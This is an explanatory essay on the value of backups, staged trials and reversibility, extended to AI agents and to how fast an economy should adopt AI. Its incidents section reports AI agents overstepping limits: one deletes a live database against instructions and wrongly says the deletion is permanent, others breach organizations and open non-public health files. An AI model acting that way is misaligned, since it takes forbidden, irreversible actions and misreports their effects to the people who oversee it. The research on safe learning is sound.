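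Kreps proved a general version of this. He assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one, and that an option which adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing after the menu has grown. Anyone whose choices meet these conditions acts as if she valued a menu x at

V(x) = Σ over s of [max over b in x of U(b, s)]

Here b is an option, s is a possible later situation, and U(b, s) is how much she would value that option in that situation, weighted by how likely the situation is. Kreps derives the list of situations from her choices between menus rather than assuming it.

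The theorem does not show what the situations are. If the table's 10 percent chance of losing 70 were replaced by a 1 percent chance of losing 700, with a gain of 27.27 the rest of the time, the three averages would be the same. Nobody could therefore tell from the firm's choice of menu whether it fears a common mishap or a rare disaster. With more options, even the kind of situation is ambiguous. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) gives an example with three options and a person who always prefers longer menus. Two lists of her possible later preferences explain this equally well, though they have no preference in common.

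They make the list unique by letting menus include lotteries, such as an even chance of one option or another. This requires that her later choices follow the standard theory of choice under risk, and that she doesn't care whether she may also pick from a menu at random. The list still does not separate the mishap from the disaster, because in both cases the firm would want the new format in one situation and the old format in the other. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, can separate them by also using people's later choices. For example, a firm that returns to the old format one time in ten is facing the mishap.

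The theorem also doesn't show that anyone ought to want flexibility. A firm that has never imagined wanting its old records back will delete the copy, and its choices will still meet both of Kreps's conditions. Ahn and Sarver can identify when a person has completely overlooked a situation that then arises, but only from her later choices, and by then the firm has already deleted the copy.

Economists also disagree about whether the model describes unforeseen cases. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) points out that Kreps's article does not deal explicitly with unawareness. Kreps proposed reading the model that way only in 1992. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the person in their model foresees her later preferences. If she does, she may not know what will happen to her, but she knows every way in which it could affect her. *Scrutiny and Conservatism*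 (2026) distinguishes wanting flexibility because one is unsure of one's future tastes from wanting it because one expects to learn facts before choosing. The firm has the second reason, since its tastes stay the same and it wants the copy because it may learn that the accounts are wrong.

More options are not always better, and Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's assumption that they are. A person may want to limit her options because she expects to be tempted, because a commitment would change how others behave, or because a long menu is hard to think about. If the firm leaves the old format available, half of its staff may keep using it, leaving the firm with two sets of records that disagree.

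Choosing a menu also takes some foresight about the kind of loss to guard against, though not about its cause. A copy of the records protects the firm against almost anything that garbles them, but it doesn't help if the agent emails one customer's details to another.

### What a backup is worth

A firm can pay to lower the cost of correcting a decision, just as it can pay for more thinking beforehand. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) defines the value of optionality as the most a decision-maker should pay to have extra actions available later. It is like the value of information, except that the decision-maker gets more choices instead of more knowledge.

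A proper backup is better than the copy in the table because it lets the firm restore the records and repeat the job for $5,000. If the firm does the best amount of thinking, a backup lowers its expected cost from $2,400 to $410, so the backup is worth up to $1,990. If the firm does no thinking, the expected cost falls from $10,000 to $500 and the backup is worth up to $9,500. A backup service that costs $2,500 is therefore worth buying for a firm that does no thinking, but not for one that does the best amount.

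If thinking can find at most 95 percent of faults, a backup is worth more when the possible loss is large.

| Loss if the fault stands, L | Value of a backup if thought can find any fault | Value if thought finds at most 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.21 | 6.64 |
| 10,000 | 6.50 | 29.59 |

In the last row, a firm without a backup should turn the job down, so the backup is worth everything the firm can earn from the job, net of the remaining costs. It is worth this much because it works against foreseen and unforeseen faults alike. The table leaves out whatever the firm does between the conversion and the discovery of the fault. If the firm takes orders for three weeks before noticing, restoring the old records loses those orders, so a is more than 5 and grows the longer the fault goes unnoticed.

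### Trying the job on part of the records

A firm without a backup can still try the job on a few records first. The earlier trial on a tenth of them always revealed a fault if there was one. Suppose instead that the agent first converts 1 percent, and that checking the results reveals a fault only four times in five. The trial itself does damage worth 1. If the fault goes unnoticed, the rest of the job does a further 99. The expected loss before any thinking falls from 10 to

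0.1 × (1 + 0.2 × 99) = 2.08

Software companies do this routinely and call it a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report the navigation app Waze's own estimate that such releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

A trial is more likely to find a fault that affects more records. If 160 customers hold two accounts, a random 1 percent sample includes at least one of them about four times in five, but if only 16 do, the chance falls to about 15 percent. If merging those 16 would do as much total damage as merging the 160, the expected loss with a 1 percent trial is 8.5, only slightly lower than with no trial.

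A larger trial would catch more but also put more records at risk. For 160 affected customers, the best size is about 3 percent, which cuts the expected loss to 0.37. For 16, it is about 16 percent, and the expected loss is still 2.1. Both results assume that the damage is spread evenly over the records and that somebody spots any bad merge in the sample. The software company New Relic describes a 2018 talk in which Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič made the same point about trial size and added that slower trials give better data but delay the release.

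The firm also has to learn about faults in the sample before it converts the rest. If the agent converts the sample on Monday and everything else on Friday, but bad merges show up only when invoices go out at the end of the month, the expected loss is $10,000 again. Suppose each week of waiting gives an even chance of noticing any fault not yet found, and each week's delay costs $500. If the firm relies on waiting alone, it should wait four weeks. The fourth week saves about $620 on average, which is more than it costs, but a fifth would save only about $310.

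Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for a trial. Engineers need a way to release the change to some users, a way to judge whether it is good or bad, and a process that uses that judgement to decide whether to release it to everyone. The last is easy to neglect. For example, a firm that has promised customers a new system by Friday will probably release it even if Monday's trial goes badly.

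### Faults that a trial cannot show

A staged release failed to catch a fault at Google in 2025. On May 29 Google added a feature to Service Control, a system that checks usage limits across its cloud services, and released the new code one region at a time. On June 12 somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. The policy reached every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them. According to Google's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, the faulty code had never run during the regional release because it needed a policy change to trigger it.

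Google released the code to every region in stages, but without testing the part that failed. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, says this happened because the fault depended on the data. Unlike the code, the policy that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) notes that two weeks passed between the release and the crash. A longer pause between regions would not have helped unless somebody had also sent the new code a policy to process.

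Other faults appear only at large scale and after a long time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people learn about by expanding it and by letting time pass. Someone who has watched it on a large scale for a week, and on a small scale for five years, may still not know what would happen over five years on a large scale. The paper's example is a side effect that appears only after enough time. A ten-year drug trial with fifty patients can miss a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and a six-month trial with 50,000 patients can miss a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

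Their model also covers a regulator dealing with a firm that knows more than she does and cares less about the harm. Expansion is irreversible, and the technology is either good or bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may expand by each date, gives her the best worst-case guarantee. She adjusts the cap as she learns more. If the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, it does so because bad news may still come, and the delay doesn't harm her. She doesn't need to know what the firm knows, but to set the cap she needs some idea of how informative her own future news will be, which she is unlikely to have for a danger nobody has imagined.

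*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports similar doubts about releasing AI models in stages. Several of the experts consulted for the paper thought that staged release would help find unforeseen risks early. Others objected that it may miss risks that appear only at a larger scale or with more varied users, and that people planning serious misuse could wait for the full release. One worried about false assurance if a trial misses a major risk.

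In the customer records example, false assurance from a trial can leave the firm slightly worse off than having no trial. Suppose that half of all possible faults appear only when the agent converts everything, so the 1 percent trial finds two in five faults instead of four in five. After a clean trial, the firm believes that the chance of a remaining fault is 2.2 percent, but it is really 6.3 percent. The firm also thinks less before starting, spending about $450, because it is relying on the trial. Its total expected cost is 2.41, compared with 2.40 without a trial.

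### Combining thinking, trials and backups

If the trial finds four out of every five faults, the firm's choices compare as follows. The last row assumes that restoring part of the records costs proportionally less.

| Protection | Expected loss with no thinking | Best b | Cost of thinking | Thinking plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.91 | 1.49 | 2.40 |
| 1% trial | 2.08 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
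| Backup | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Backup and 1% trial | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

In this example the trial, the backup and thinking ahead are substitutes, so having one makes the others less useful. The trial saves about $1,270 by itself but only $300 if the firm already has a backup. With a backup, the whole job serves as a trial, since the firm can run it, look at the result and start again. A firm with both should spend about $5 on thinking, enough to read the instructions once.

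Thinking and a trial become complements, each making the other more useful, when the loss is so large that neither is enough alone. Suppose the loss L is 10,000 and thinking finds at most 95 percent of faults. Running the agent then loses 22 on average with thinking alone and 178 with the trial alone, but gains about 17.5 with both. Someone who valued the trial and the thinking separately would reject both and turn down a job worth doing. *Multichoice Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulated company acquisition, where judging staging, learning and flexibility one at a time could mislead the buyer.

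The example also assumes that a trial catches four in five of the faults that staff failed to foresee. That is optimistic if the same staff check the trial. People who never thought about customers with two accounts are unlikely to look for them in the sample, and they may choose a sample of tidy records. A trial helps most when somebody else checks it, or when customers notice the errors themselves.

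Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, treats a trial of an AI system as a way to build skill, not to find faults. In his model, a trial is better than waiting exactly when the skill it builds is worth more than the trial costs, so great uncertainty alone does not justify one. He also cites a warning from Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every step-by-step project is a real option. The firm must truly have the right to stop, its loss from stopping must be limited, and it must still have a meaningful decision to make.

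### When the way back fails

The firm's lowest expected cost is 0.68 with the untested backup, which fails one time in twenty, and 0.41 with a backup that is certain to work. Testing the backup before the job is therefore worth up to $275 if the firm can replace a bad one for free.

Testing a backup under normal conditions doesn't show whether it will work after a fault, and the fault itself may damage it. If the agent can write to both the records and the backup, instructions that merge the accounts may merge them in both places. Suppose the backup works in every test but fails half the time when the agent has made a mistake. A fault then costs 52.5 on average. A firm that still expects one failure in twenty will stop thinking at b = 0.49, and its total expected cost will be 2.84. Without a backup, the firm would have been more careful and its expected cost would have been lower.

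Google had prepared a way to reverse its Service Control release, a "red button" that would switch off the new policy checks. According to Cyber Security News, engineers found the cause of the crash within 10 minutes and had used the button within 40. But BTW Media reports that the crash widely impaired the systems customers needed to inspect, change or restore their services, although most computing resources that were already running kept working. A customer who planned to recover by starting new servers would have been relying on those impaired systems.

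Undoing a decision can also depend on another person's agreement. Tirole's correction cost includes the risk that talks about a change break down. If the contractor would repair the records for 5 but the two sides have a one in ten chance of failing to agree, a fault costs the firm and the contractor a combined 14.5 on average, nearly three times the cost of the repair.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a step is reversible until somebody tries to reverse it. Mäler asks how far a planner should go when there is a probability q that her first step will prove permanent. He finds that she should go less far than if she knew she could undo the step, but at least as far as if she knew she couldn't. The higher q is, the less far she should go.

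Suppose the planner is clearing forest, and the first hectare is worth $100 this decade, the next $99, and so on. There is an even chance that she will later want all of the forest back, in which case every hectare she cannot restore costs her $100. If she is certain to be able to restore the forest for free, she should clear 100 hectares. If it is certain not to grow back, each cleared hectare has an expected later cost of $50, so she should clear 50. If the chance that it won't grow back is q, she should clear 100 − 50q hectares, so a one in five chance reduces the area to 90 hectares.

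If she can first clear a single hectare and see whether the trees return, she may find out what q is. But trees take decades to return, and a forest may be able to fill a one-hectare gap but not a hundred-hectare one.

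## AI agents and actions that cannot be undone

A firm can restore its customer records from a good backup. But an AI agent may also send emails, pay bills and publish software, and the results of those actions reach people the firm does not control.

| Action | What the firm can put right | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Changing or deleting files that have a working backup | The contents as of the last backup | Anything added since then |
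| Changing or deleting files without a backup | Whatever staff can rebuild from emails, paper or memory | The rest |
| Making a payment | The money, if the recipient or the bank will return it | The money, if they refuse |
| Sending a message | A false impression, by sending a correction | The fact that somebody has read the message |
| Publishing software | The public listing, by withdrawing or replacing it | Copies that people have already run, and what those copies did |
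| Disclosing information | Passwords and keys, by changing them | Facts that stay true, such as a medical history |

In every row, the correction cost, a, tends to rise with time. A bank can stop a payment more easily on the day it is made than a month later. The firm can therefore make some actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding the agent's emails for an hour so that staff can cancel them. The table leaves out the loss, L. A thank-you note is as permanent as an email that contains another customer's bank details, but few people would mind if the agent sent the note by mistake.

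Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, calls a digital action consequentially irreversible when its legal, financial, reputational or institutional effects spread through human systems and nobody can undo them. One example is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. But a trader can usually sell what he has just bought, losing only the trading costs and any fall in the price, so the trade may cost only a modest amount to correct. Publishing a court sentence, another of Li's examples, is harder to take back.

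Li also argues that programs built to maximize expected value commit too early, citing work by Arrow and Fisher and by Dixit and Pindyck. But those economists also used models that maximize expected value, and an agent that includes the value of being able to wait in its calculations avoids the error they identified.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him the deletion could not be reversed, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would start automatically separating live databases from test ones.

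Lemkin's loss was small because he did not believe the agent. In the customer records example, a firm that wrongly believes its backup is useless loses $100,000 when it could have paid $5,000. An agent's description of its action is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone can undo it.

In the second case, Anthropic found that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a software package that ran on 15 systems. Withdrawing a package stops new installations but doesn't undo what it did on machines that have already run it. Each machine's owner has to find out what the package did there and repair any damage.

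In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. Opening a file leaves it unchanged, so a backup has nothing to restore. The people responsible can close the gap that gave the agent access and delete any copies, but they cannot undo the access itself.

Many safeguards would treat opening a file as harmless. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, sorts an agent's tools into those that read information (lookup), check something (verify) and change something (commit). Only commit tools count as critical actions. This is sensible for a simulated travel agency, but a firm that required approval only for commit tools would let an agent read any file it could reach.

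### Whether current agents stop in time

Liu and colleagues describe an agent that a user asks to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and reports that it could not complete the booking, leaving the traveler without a flight. It could have looked for the seat first with almost no effort, since the search did not require canceling anything.

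The test has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change means it should refuse or ask a question. For example, a detail may be missing from the request, a tool may fail, or two records may contradict each other. The agent could notice the problem before acting in 166 pairs, and only after it had started in the other 97. Liu and colleagues checked the log of each agent's actions and used another AI model to judge its final reply.

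An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 scored below 50 percent. These scores are lower than they would be if each version counted separately, so an agent that got each version right 77 percent of the time, independently, would score only about 59 percent on the pairs.

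These figures do not show how often agents cause irreversible damage. About half of the tasks require only a report or an analysis, so the worst outcome is a wrong answer. The environments are simulated, each model attempted each task only once, and companies have released newer models since. But Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so a model that is better at booking flights will not necessarily be better at checking first that a seat is available.

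### A penalty for closing off the future

One way to make an agent treat irreversible steps differently is to train it to do so. Researchers have mostly tried this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. If the program is rewarded for crossing a room quickly, it will break a vase in its way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted a general penalty that would protect things like the vase without anyone having to list them. A flat ban on irreversible actions would not work, because an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs.

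In one proposal, an AI agent receives at each step the reward for its task minus β × d, where d measures how much the agent has changed the world and β sets the weight of this penalty. If d measures only whether the agent can still return to an earlier state, the penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without increasing the penalty.

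Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over s of max[R(s′; s) − R(now; s), 0]

S is the set of all possible states, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The baseline s′ is the state used for comparison. This measure, called relative reachability, counts the situations that the agent has made unavailable, much as Kreps's menus list the options a person still has.

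Suppose a room holds four vases, each whole or broken, which makes 16 possible states. Breaking one vase puts 8 of them out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking two puts 12 out of reach, so d is 0.75, and breaking all four raises d to 0.94. The second vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the first, although it may be worth just as much to its owner. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using weights learned from human feedback. This would bring L into the penalty, but someone would have to decide which states matter more.

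It is also difficult to choose the baseline against which an agent's effects are measured. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent may try to stop other people from changing things. If it is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to cancel out its own good work. A third option is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action.

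They tested these choices in small simulated grids. In one, a customer at a conveyor-belt restaurant is about to eat sushi, and the agent should leave it alone. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls, and should not put it back on the belt. In the third, the agent has to move a box without pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck. A score of 1 means the best possible behavior, and 0 means the behavior to avoid.

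| Test | No penalty | Baseline: the starting state | Baseline: never having acted | Baseline: skipping the latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | Performs well | 0 | Performs well |
| Box | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

The last three columns use the version of relative reachability in which states that take longer to reach count for less. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the sushi away from the customer, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. With the second baseline, the agent saves the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. An agent with no penalty did well in both tests, so a badly chosen penalty caused harm that mostly would not have occurred without it.

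The last baseline passed all three tests but has weaknesses. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, skipping any action would cause a crash, so the agent gets no penalty under this baseline for spilling coffee in the car. Krakovna and colleagues also computed the reachability of every state from every other and used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction. They say the exact measure is not practical beyond such grids, and a company's email system has far more states than a room with four vases.

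### Learning from the order of events

An agent may be able to learn which steps are irreversible without a list of states. People can tell that a film is running backward when a broken glass reassembles itself. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to reinforcement learning. They shuffled pairs of observations from an agent's history and trained a neural network to predict which had come first. If the network can predict the order with near certainty, the step between the two observations is probably irreversible. When the agent moves back and forth between two situations, the network's predictions are no better than chance.

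Grinsztajn and colleagues define the reversibility of an action as the highest probability, over everything the agent could do next, of getting back to the situation it was in before the action. Their network estimates something simpler, the probability that the earlier situation appears after the later one. They proved that this estimate is at least half the agent's chance of returning if it keeps behaving as it does now. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means that this chance is at most 10 percent.

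This covers only what the agent tends to do, while a firm wants to know what anyone could do. To estimate that, the theory requires the agent to try every action with probability at least ρ. If an action can be undone in K steps, the estimate is then at least ρ^K/2. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck, undoing one push takes 17 moves. With ρ = 0.05, the minimum is then about 4 in 10²³, which is too small to be useful. The estimates were still close to the truth in Sokoban, so the method worked better than the theory guarantees.

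One version of the agent loses reward for steps that look irreversible. With no other reward, it learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for the maximum of 200 steps, because a falling pole is hard to bring back up. In Sokoban, adding the penalty improved an existing agent, which then solved all 1,000 levels.

A stricter version rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold, and picks again. Grinsztajn and colleagues applied it to random actions in a longer pole-balancing test of up to 50,000 steps, and the pole seemed to stay up indefinitely. Two standard learning methods reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent had to reach a goal without spoiling grass by stepping on it. With the stricter method, it spoiled no grass during training, though it learned more slowly.

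That agent could avoid the grass because the network had already learned from a random agent that trampled it in a simulation that could be restarted. For an agent that works with a firm's real customers, somebody would first have to collect examples of irreversible mistakes, from a copy of the system or from other firms. The network also can't learn L from the order of events. Sent emails are not unsent, so a network trained on a firm's records would mark a thank-you note and an email leaking bank details as equally irreversible.

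*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the 2021 method for looking only a fixed time ahead and using one threshold for every situation. The newer method keeps a running estimate of whether the agent returns within K steps and rolls back after a bad step, which helps only where rollback is possible. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned reversibility classifier to decide when an agent needs outside intervention. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a new benchmark for agents that nobody resets.

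### When one mistake ends the learning

Algorithms that learn by trial and error often come with a mathematical guarantee about regret, which is how much worse the agent does than a good reference policy, such as the best one available. Usually the guarantee is that total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of only 0.1 percent, which is excellent if each mistake does little harm. But if each mistake has a 1 percent chance of being fatal, the agent's chance of surviving all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

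In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between two unlabeled actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by choosing, and by then it cannot change the outcome.

Most guarantees avoid this problem by assuming either that the agent can always get back to any state or that somebody resets it at regular intervals. A less obvious way to avoid it is to compare the agent with the best it could do from its current state. After the bad action, the agent then has no further regret, because every later action is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and a reference policy from the same state and compare their total rewards, so an agent that chooses wrongly where the reference chose rightly has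 regret at every later step.

### Asking before an unfamiliar step

When trial and error could do permanent harm, an agent may be able to ask somebody who already knows what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI system, for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of the steps.

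Plaut and colleagues prove that asking a mentor for help is not always enough to avoid a catastrophe. In the worst case, any agent that asks about a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right answer in one doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

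The agent can do better under four assumptions:

- The mentor always answers and follows a fixed policy. The mentor can make mistakes, but the guarantee only brings the agent close to the mentor's level.
- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's answer for situation x′ in situation x adds at most κ × ‖x − x′‖ to the risk, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two and κ is a constant. (Plaut and colleagues write L for κ.)
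- The mentor's policy comes from a known set that is simple enough to learn. Its complexity, d, is either its Littlestone dimension or, if the situations do not cluster too tightly, its VC dimension. These are two standard measures of how hard a set of rules is to learn.
- The agent can tell how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

The agent keeps a list of policies that the mentor might be following, asks an occasional question at random, and gives more weight to the policies that fit the answers. It normally acts on one of these policies. If the situation is too far from every earlier one where the mentor gave the same answer, it asks instead. The expected regret and number of questions are then at most a constant multiple of

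regret: (dκ/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × [(d/σ) × log T + Dⁿ]

Here n is the number of features that describe a situation, and D is the largest distance between two situations. The more tightly situations can cluster, the smaller σ is, and σ drops out when d is the Littlestone dimension.

The guarantee works because, as the number of steps grows, the risk from each mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. In one dimension over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each happens in a situation so close to one the agent has asked about that the mistake's risk is about 1 in 10,000, so the total risk is about 1 percent.

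The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. The table shows only the powers of T in the bounds, for a million steps.

| Number of dimensions, n | Share of steps on which the agent asks | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 |

With ten dimensions, the agent would need 10⁴² steps before the same formula brought the share down to 10 percent. These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent might need to ask much less. In a 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to an agent that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world where its actions have lasting effects. They acknowledge that the method is not ready for practical use, that with many dimensions the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps, and that reliably recognizing unfamiliar situations is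 an open problem. They suggest giving the agent past examples to start with, so that it needs to ask fewer questions.

The second assumption can fail with the customer records. Two accounts that belong to one customer may look almost exactly like an accidental duplicate, for which merging was the right answer. The agent would treat the case as familiar and merge them without asking. Plaut and colleagues reply, in effect, that a good description of the two cases would place them far apart, but writing that description requires knowing that the difference matters. Even if the agent does ask, a mentor who has never thought about customers with two accounts may approve the merge.

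### The cost of asking too often

If the mentor always answers correctly, asking about a single step is worthwhile when the chance of a fault multiplied by min(a, L) is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose each question takes $5 of an employee's time. If a backup limits the cost of a fault to $5,000, the agent should ask when the chance of a fault is above 1 in 1,000. If the fault would cost $100,000, it should ask when the chance is above 1 in 20,000.

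An employee who has to answer many questions will think less about each one, so an agent that asks too often can make an irreversible mistake more likely. The best plan for the firm without a backup was to spend about $1,490 on thinking and catch 91 percent of faults. Suppose an employee has $1,490 worth of time for all of the agent's questions in a week, and one of them concerns the irreversible conversion. If the agent also asks about nine steps that a backup covers, and the employee divides the time equally, the chance of catching a fault in the conversion falls from 91 percent to 45 percent. With 99 other questions, it falls to 16 percent.

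The extra questions catch some faults in the other steps. If each of those nine steps has the same 10 percent chance of a fault, and a fault costs $5,000 to correct, the total expected loss is still about $8,000 when the employee divides the time equally, but $5,400 when all of it goes to the conversion.

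## How fast to adopt AI when adoption cannot be reversed

A firm that lets an AI agent convert its customer records mainly puts its own records at risk. When schools rebuild their teaching around chatbots, or banks replace loan officers with software, thousands of organizations may take a step that is hard to reverse at about the same time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should take such steps when the technology may turn out to be harmful. In one of their examples, secondary schools may be unable to remove language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

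### When an industry should switch

In their model, every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to do more harm than good wherever people use it. Industries that have not switched lose nothing. The others switch back if they can, but some cannot.

An industry should switch when a year's gain from the new technology is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

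αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

On the left, αQ_N is what the industry would produce this year with the new technology and Q_O what it would produce with the old one. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The product μλη is the chance that the industry gets stuck this year.

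The term in brackets is the size of the loss. A stuck industry gives up its old output, which would have grown at the rate g_O. Society discounts future output at the rate ρ, so the old output is worth Q_O/(ρ − g_O) today. The industry also does δQ_N of damage a year, which exceeds what it produces by (δ − α)Q_N. This net harm grows at the rate g_N as the technology improves. The rule resembles Bernanke's rule for investors, under which they compare the cost of delay with the probability of a mistake multiplied by its size.

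People learn about the danger only as time passes. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the probability that one is coming, so more industries should switch to AI, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

To see how long this might take, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent probability of disaster. That is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries that have switched then cannot switch back. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output with the new technology. The two technologies start out equally good, but the old one grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent.

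They report full adoption after about 40 years at 2.6 percent and almost 60 years at 3.8 percent. Their formula gives the following shares before full adoption, as long as no disaster has happened.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Industries that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Industries that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13% | 0 | 0.4% |
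| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Adoption of the faster technology should start earlier, in about year 9 instead of year 18, but after about year 22 fewer industries should be using it. To see why, suppose that an industry in year 30 would produce 100 a year with the old technology and that a disaster would do damage worth twice its output with the new technology.

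At 2.6 percent growth, the new technology produces about 120, which is 20 more than the old one. If the industry got stuck with the new technology, it would lose old output worth 5,000 today and do net harm worth about 8,550. The chance of getting stuck in any one year is 0.13 percent, so the expected loss from using the technology for a year is about 18. This is less than the gain of 20, so the industry should switch.

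At 3.8 percent growth, the new technology produces about 172, a gain of 72. But the net harm is now worth about 85,800, because it starts out larger and grows almost as fast as society discounts it. The expected loss is 120, so the industry should wait even though the technology is much better. As g_N approaches ρ, the share of industries that should have switched by any given year falls to zero. The benefits are then so large and last so long that a few years' delay hardly reduces them, while the harm from getting stuck is very large.

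This result depends on assuming that the harm grows with the technology and never ends. At 3.8 percent growth, 82 percent of the net harm in the example comes more than a century after the disaster. When Acemoglu and Lensman keep the damage at its initial size in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth speeds up adoption. Faster growth also speeds up adoption if stuck industries can stop using the technology after 20 years, a case they do not consider. The table shows when the last industry should switch under each assumption.

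| Assumption about the harm | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the technology and lasts forever | Year 43 | Year 59 |
| Stays at its initial size and lasts forever | Year 21 | Year 10 |
| Grows with the technology and lasts 20 years | Year 25 | Year 15 |

Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption that damage grows by arguing that people can do more harm with a more capable system if they misuse it. That is plausible for cyberattacks or disinformation. It is harder to believe that an industry would remain stuck with a disastrous technology for centuries, an assumption that matters as much to the result. If a way out took 20 years to build, the wait at 3.8 percent growth would be more than 40 years shorter.

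Faster growth also speeds up adoption in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output. These industries should still switch gradually, so that they aren't locked into the new technology before it is far enough ahead of the old one to be worth its damage. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it will be large is a reason to wait longer, even if the average damage is small.

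### Why firms switch too soon

Firms that bear only part of the damage switch earlier than they should. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms bear the square root of the damage multiple, so if an industry would do damage worth four times its output, its firms count only twice its output. With 2.6 percent growth, their formula then has 92 percent of industries using the new technology in year 30 instead of 29 percent. With 3.8 percent growth, it has 37 percent instead of 14 percent.

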